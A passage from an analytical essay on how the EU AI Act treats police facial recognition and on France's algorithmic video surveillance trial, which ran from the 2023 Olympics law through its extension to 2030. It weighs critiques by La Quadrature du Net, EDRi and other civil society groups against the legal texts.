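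The documents are good evidence of what France asked for, and the law matches that request on national security. They are weaker evidence that France alone secured this result, because eight other governments said they agreed. The French government did not answer the journalists' questions before publication.

Anton Ekker, a Dutch digital rights lawyer, expects the exemptions to matter little in practice. He told Maggiore and colleagues that it is "not correct" to conclude from an exception that something is allowed, because many national and constitutional laws still protect people's rights. He is right about the law. The preamble states that the Act is not meant to give the police the legal basis they need to process personal data, and live searches stay illegal until a state passes its own law. Rosamunde van Brakel, who teaches the law and ethics of AI in Brussels, was less reassured,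 replying that oversight usually begins after the violation and that the people most affected are often the least able to complain.

### Two verdicts on the Act

The day after the Council's final vote, La Quadrature du Net wrote in *With the AI Act adopted, the techno-solutionist gold-rush can continue* that all the kinds of police AI that Technopolice fights "seem to be permitted", from algorithmic video surveillance to predictive policing. It said France bore a "historic responsibility" for this.

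Much of its reading stands up. The ban does stop at live identification, the exceptions are broad, and software that scores neighbourhoods for crime risk does seem to escape both the bans and the high-risk rules. But it overstates the case in several places:

- It tells readers that the police may use AI to infer race or political opinions. This takes the loosest reading of Article 5(1)(g) as settled and leaves out the preamble.
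- Some predictive policing is illegal. Article 5(1)(d) bans software that predicts whether a person will commit a crime solely from profiling or personality traits.
- It warns that companies can declare their own products harmless under a "filter" in Article 6(3). That is a real weakness, but the filter never applies to systems that profile people.
- It suggests that Article 5(2) covers many uses of AVS, although that paragraph concerns only systems that identify people.
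- It writes that any use escapes the ban once it is not live, and does not mention the limits on retrospective searches in Article 26(10).

The smaller errors concern the exclusion for scientific research, which is in Article 2(6), not 2(3), and covers only systems developed and used solely for research. The most important omission is that the Act forbids live facial recognition by the police, one of the things Technopolice fights, unless a national parliament decides otherwise.

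Five days later, EDRi published *How to fight Biometric Mass Surveillance after the AI Act* (2024), a guide for activists that is about as critical of the text. EDRi calls the law "largely disappointing" and the bans "full of holes", and fears that the exceptions will legitimise live facial recognition in countries that had never explicitly allowed it. But it treats the partial bans as a precedent, because the EU has now accepted that some uses of AI are incompatible with a democratic society. It also tells campaigners that states can extend the bans at any time, and the Act does expressly permit stricter national laws on both live and retrospective searches.

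The guide optimistically describes retrospective police searches as "de-facto banned" until states update their laws, but Article 26(10) contains no such condition. It has a stronger case on live RBI, which the police may use only to "confirm" the identity of a specific person. EDRi, supported by the law professor Douwe Korff, takes this to rule out fishing expeditions.

The two organisations disagree more about what to do next than about what the Act says. EDRi sees room for up to 27 national campaigns, with the best chances in Germany and Austria, whose governments had been the most critical of live remote biometric identification. The French government had argued for wider exceptions, so a stricter French law must have seemed unlikely to La Quadrature du Net, which called for "other means of struggle".

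### A ban on facial recognition itself

By 2026 La Quadrature du Net was asking for more than the coalition ever had. In *Pourquoi nous sommes contre la reconnaissance faciale*, published on 2 November 2026, the association rejects any improvement of the legal framework and demands that facial recognition be banned "purely and simply". The text comes from a March 2026 brochure on what the police may do during identity checks. It places the technology in a long French history of measuring bodies to control people, from Alphonse Bertillon's police files of the 1880s to the identity card introduced under the Vichy regime. The association even objects to facial recognition for unlocking phones and at airport gates, which the 2022 amendments had expressly left alone, because it considers these uses unnecessary and a first step towards wider use.

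It republished the text because the justice minister, Gérald Darmanin, had announced that facial recognition would be used to identify participants in the ongoing protests. French police already compare faces from recorded images with the TAJ police file. Under Article 26(10), identifying people merely because they had marched would be unlawful, since marching is not a crime, but police could lawfully identify someone filmed smashing a window without authorisation. Neither rule applies until December 2027, so until then protesters have to rely on data protection law and the French courts.

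## How did the French Olympics experiment figure in the European debate?

In 2023 France became the first EU member state to explicitly legalise algorithmic video surveillance (AVS), while the EU institutions were still negotiating the AI Act. Campaigners in other countries treated the French law as a warning. They predicted that the trial it authorised would outlast the Paris Olympics and set a precedent for other governments. The trial was supposed to end on 31 March 2025, but French law now allows it until 31 December 2030. The clearest example of imitation so far is within France itself.

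### What the 2023 law allowed

Article 10 of the law of 19 May 2023 let software analyse live images from surveillance cameras and drones. Campaigners often call it Article 7, its number in the bill (Conseil constitutionnel, file for *Décision n° 2023-850 DC*, 2023). The article applied to sporting, recreational and cultural gatherings especially exposed to terrorism or serious threats to people's safety, and to the transport and roads serving them. The Olympics were only one such gathering. La Quadrature du Net's *Loi RIPOST adoptée* (2026) mentions Taylor Swift concerts, the NRJ Music Awards and Paris Saint-Germain matches.

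A decree of August 2023 limited the software to detecting eight kinds of situation: an abandoned object, a weapon, a person or vehicle going the wrong way, someone in a forbidden area, a person on the ground after a fall, a sudden crowd movement, an overly dense crowd, and a fire. The law banned facial recognition, any other biometric identification, any processing of biometric data, and automatic links with other police files. An alert could only draw an operator's attention to the screen, and no one could take a decision against a person based on the alert alone. The prefect, who represents the state in each département, had to authorise each use, and an authorisation lasted at most a month before it had to be renewed.

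The government argued that millions of spectators were coming to Paris, that operators could not watch hundreds of screens at once, and that software alerting them to the start of a crush might save lives. The law also addressed an objection from the CNIL, which had said in 2022 that the police could not use such software to detect offences without a specific law. Technopolice had shown that towns were using it anyway.

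Opponents challenged Article 10 before the Constitutional Council. La Quadrature du Net (2023) and its allies submitted a brief that argued the article was unconstitutional and explained in plain language how AVS works. The Council upheld the article on 17 May 2023. It accepted that automatic analysis greatly increases the amount and precision of the information police can draw from images, and that this calls for special safeguards. It found the law's safeguards sufficient because the law covered only serious risks to people, not to property alone, banned biometric techniques, and kept humans in control of the software. The Council added one binding condition, that the prefect must end an authorisation immediately once the reasons for it no longer hold.

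The Council counted the ban on biometric data as a safeguard, but it did not settle whether software can analyse people's posture without breaking that ban. The government and the campaigners disagreed on this point.

### Two letters to the French deputies

In early March 2023, 38 organisations asked the deputies of the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, to consider rejecting the article. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL) led the effort with La Quadrature du Net and Amnesty International France, according to ECNL's *Civil society open letter on the proposed French law* (2023). EDRi's *The AI video surveillance measures in the Olympics Games 2024 law* (2023) also names La Quadrature du Net among the organisations behind the letter. However, La Quadrature du Net is not among the 38 signatories in the full text, published by ARTICLE 19 as *Civil society public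 letter on the proposed French law*. Only two signatories list France as their base, and one is a national association of football supporters, whose members were likely to be among the first people monitored by the software.

The signatories feared that people would avoid protests and other public gatherings if software monitored them. They also objected that the law would treat begging or standing still in a group as "atypical", which would harm homeless and disabled people. This fear was reasonable in March, because the bill left the list of situations to a later decree, but the eight situations in the August decree include neither begging nor loitering.

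The organisations questioned the effectiveness of algorithmic video surveillance (AVS) by citing a study commissioned by the French gendarmerie, which had found video surveillance of little use. That study concerned ordinary cameras, so it is weak evidence about software designed to detect crowd crushes. The organisations argued more convincingly that the government had to prove the need for AVS and had not done so.

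They also predicted that AVS would probably survive beyond 2025, arguing that "exceptional" security powers rarely disappear and that earlier Olympic Games had left some in place. They warned that the law would set a precedent for other European countries, naming Portugal and Serbia, which had tried without success to legalise biometric surveillance.

About 40 members of the European Parliament also sent the deputies a letter opposing the article. The letter is the most direct sign that the French bill had become an issue in the Parliament, which was negotiating the AI Act, but it is poor evidence that the bill changed anyone's position there. The Parliament's position in its June 2023 vote on the AI Act was much the same as in its resolution of October 2021, which came well before the French bill.

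The letters did not stop the French law. ECNL complained that the deputies had merely moved the end of the trial from July 2025 to December 2024. The final text gave the police until 31 March 2025.

### A person lying on the ground

The dispute over whether AVS processed biometric data mattered because processing such data would have required the French government to show that the software was strictly necessary, not merely useful.

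If a woman faints outside a stadium, the software detects a human shape in the image, separates it from the pavement, classifies it as horizontal and sends an alert. It does not store a template of her face or compare her with anyone.

The GDPR's definition of biometric data, which the EU directive on police data repeats, fits this case only in part. The footage of the woman is personal data if someone could recognise her, and measuring her posture is arguably technical processing of a physical characteristic. But the data must also allow or confirm her unique identification, and her posture does neither, because anyone who faints ends up in much the same position. If she fainted again the next day, the software could not identify her as the same woman.

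The 38 organisations argued that separating a person from the background "will amount to 'unique identification'". They cited guidelines on video devices by the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national data protection authorities. The guidelines do not support such a broad reading. In one of their examples, a camera that sorts passers-by by age and gender to choose an advertisement does not perform biometric identification, as long as the system creates no templates that could be used to recognise someone again. The GDPR mentions "singling out" a person, but as a test of whether data are personal at all. The organisations seem to have applied this test to a question about biometric data.

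Their argument would be stronger against software that did more. A system that recognised the woman's gait from one camera to the next would be distinguishing her from everyone else, even without knowing her name. That could well meet the GDPR definition, and the French law forbids this kind of processing. The organisations therefore had good reason to worry about what AVS could become, but their case against the eight functions the government allowed was weaker.

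The AI Act's definition of biometric data does not require unique identification, so data on the woman's posture might qualify. Some doubt remains because, under the preamble, the term should be interpreted in light of the GDPR. French officials could therefore be right under the GDPR that their software processes no biometric data, but wrong under the AI Act.

Even so, the Act's bans would not cover the software. It identifies nobody, so the ban on live RBI does not apply, and it infers nothing about the woman's race, religion or politics, so neither does the ban on biometric categorisation. In 2023 the organisations had warned that AVS might conflict with the future Act, since some members of the European Parliament wanted to prohibit biometric categorisation entirely, but the final ban is too narrow to create that conflict.

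The Act treats software that claims to read a person's intentions from their movements as emotion recognition, which is "high-risk" in the street and banned only in workplaces and schools. But the preamble excludes the mere detection of obvious gestures and movements, so a fall detector is probably not even high-risk.

The French case offered only limited evidence about the ban the negotiators were discussing. No version of the ban on identification would have covered France's Olympics software, so France did not need the exceptions it was seeking from the other governments in order to use it. The French law was better evidence for La Quadrature du Net's long-standing complaint that a fight centred on facial recognition would leave algorithmic video surveillance (AVS) unaffected.

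### What the evaluation found

The law required an evaluation, which the government assigned to a committee chaired by Christian Vigouroux, a former senior member of the Conseil d'État. The committee's report did not clearly support either side.

In the debate recorded in the Assemblée nationale's *Deuxième séance du lundi 02 février 2026* (2026), a critical deputy read out some of the findings. Performance was hard to assess and varied with the type of situation. Results for crowd movements were "still uncertain" and needed improvement. The operators also had trouble defining which areas the software should protect, which presumably affected the alerts for people entering forbidden zones. The deputy chose these passages to argue against the trial, but the one on crowd movements is damaging in any context, because preventing a crush was among the best reasons for using AVS at the Olympics.

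French politicians drew three different conclusions from the evaluation:

- Supporters of an extension, in an amendment published by the Assemblée nationale, wrote that the trial had demonstrated the operational value of the software for detecting risks in large gatherings, and called the outcome positive.
- Socialist deputies argued the opposite. Vicot, Saulignac and colleagues (2026), in *Amendement N° CL318*, wrote that the evaluations had revealed the system's ineffectiveness.
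- The rapporteur on the bill for the 2030 Winter Games told the law committee that the evaluations allowed no definitive conclusions, partly because time had been too short, according to the record of the Assemblée nationale. She supported continuing the trial.

The rapporteur's reading fits the quoted findings best. "Uncertain" results neither show that the software works nor prove that it is useless. They also describe 2024 products, and image analysis has improved quickly since then.

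Her conclusion is more debatable than her reading. If good results justify keeping AVS and unclear results justify testing it longer, only a clear failure could end the trial. A second trial would need an agreed measure of success, such as how many alerts led to a useful intervention and how many wasted an operator's time.

### From March 2025 to December 2030

Parliament first tried to extend the trial through an amendment to a law on transport security. The Constitutional Council struck the amendment down on 24 April 2025 because French amendments must have at least an indirect link with the original bill, and it found none (La Quadrature du Net, 2025). The Council did not rule on the merits of AVS. The trial had expired three weeks earlier, so it had no legal basis for almost a year.

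Parliament revived the experiment until 31 December 2027 in the law of 20 March 2026 on the 2030 Winter Games, according to an amendment published by the Assemblée nationale. The end date is odd because the Games in the French Alps take place more than two years later, in February 2030. The rapporteur justified the early start by saying that preparations for Paris, including those for AVS, had run short of time.

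Only months later, the government proposed in Article 19 of its RIPOST bill to widen the trial and prolong it to the end of 2030. The bill is a broad security law best known for its measures against illegal rave parties and street racing. In June the law committee of the Assemblée nationale adopted an amendment by Vicot and colleagues that deleted the article. Molac (2026), in *Amendement N° CL268*, called the evaluation very mixed and objected that Parliament had only just renewed the trial. Other deputies proposed to restore the article, and the final text adopted by the deputies on 21 July 2026 included it, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Projet de loi visant à offrir des réponses immédiates* (2026).

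The main change is the addition of permanent places. The text published by the Sénat, the upper house, allows AVS in and around buildings and other places open to the public that are particularly exposed to terrorism or serious threats to people's safety, either permanently or because of exceptional circumstances. The interior minister draws up the list. A large railway station could be on it all year round, with no concert or match nearby. The length of an authorisation depends on the place:

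- At gatherings, the limit is still one month, renewable.
- At places exposed to a risk because of exceptional circumstances, it is three months, also renewable.
- At places with a permanent risk, the authorisation lasts as long as the one for the cameras themselves, which in France is normally five years.
- For drones, it lasts as long as the permission to fly them with cameras.

In its summary of the law, La Quadrature du Net mentions only the three-month limit and warns that renewals could make the surveillance almost permanent. This understates the problem, because at a site that the minister has classed as permanently at risk, a single authorisation could last until the trial ends in December 2030. The law does require the authorities to suspend an authorisation as soon as its conditions no longer hold, much as the Constitutional Council demanded in 2023, but that requirement will matter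 less at such a site.

According to an amendment published by the Assemblée nationale in defence of the extension, the purposes of AVS would remain strictly the same, namely preventing terrorism and serious threats to people's safety. The listed risks are the same, but the 2023 law tied them to the security of particular gatherings, and the new text no longer does. The new text also adds "events" to the sporting, recreational and cultural occasions in the 2023 law without saying what kind of event, and a prefect might try to use that word for a political march.

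On 14 August 2026 the Constitutional Council upheld most of the law, according to RTL's *Une "intransigeance avec la délinquance* (2026). It objected to the rules on pseudonyms for police officers, among other provisions, as Boursorama's *Tous les policiers et gendarmes sous pseudonyme?* (2026) reported. The AVS provision remained in the published law. La Quadrature du Net identifies it as Article 50 and confirms the 2030 end date and the extension to permanent places. In September the minister's list was still unknown, and so was whether the evaluation committee would continue.

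### Did the warnings come true?

The 38 organisations were right that AVS would not disappear after 2025. It is still officially an experiment, and Parliament must vote again for it to continue after 2030. The gap in 2025 shows that an extension was not automatic. But Parliament has since renewed the trial twice, the second time within four months and with a much wider scope, without waiting for a new evaluation. The addition of permanent places is the change that best supports the prediction, because neither the Olympics nor any other temporary event can explain it.

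The warning about other countries has less support. Portugal and Serbia made their attempts before the French law existed, so they are not evidence that anyone copied it. But a government that now wants AVS can cite the French law as a model. The law has a constitutional ruling in its favour, and because it bans facial recognition, it is easier to defend abroad than one that permits it.

The Assemblée nationale has passed a bill at first reading that would extend the Olympics model to shops, letting them test AVS against theft until the end of 2027. The Assemblée's committee report shows that the bill includes safeguards from Article 10. But it omits the exclusion of risks to property alone, which was one reason the Constitutional Council approved the Olympics trial. The bill has since stalled. Its sponsor, Paul Midy, tried to add the same measure to the RIPOST law, but the joint committee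 of the two houses rejected it.

AVS may next be extended to street protests. In October 2026 two senators, David Margueritte and Olivier Bitz, proposed wider use of drones and AVS in policing demonstrations, according to *Maintien de l'ordre* (2026), a programme by Au Poste, which strongly opposes the idea.
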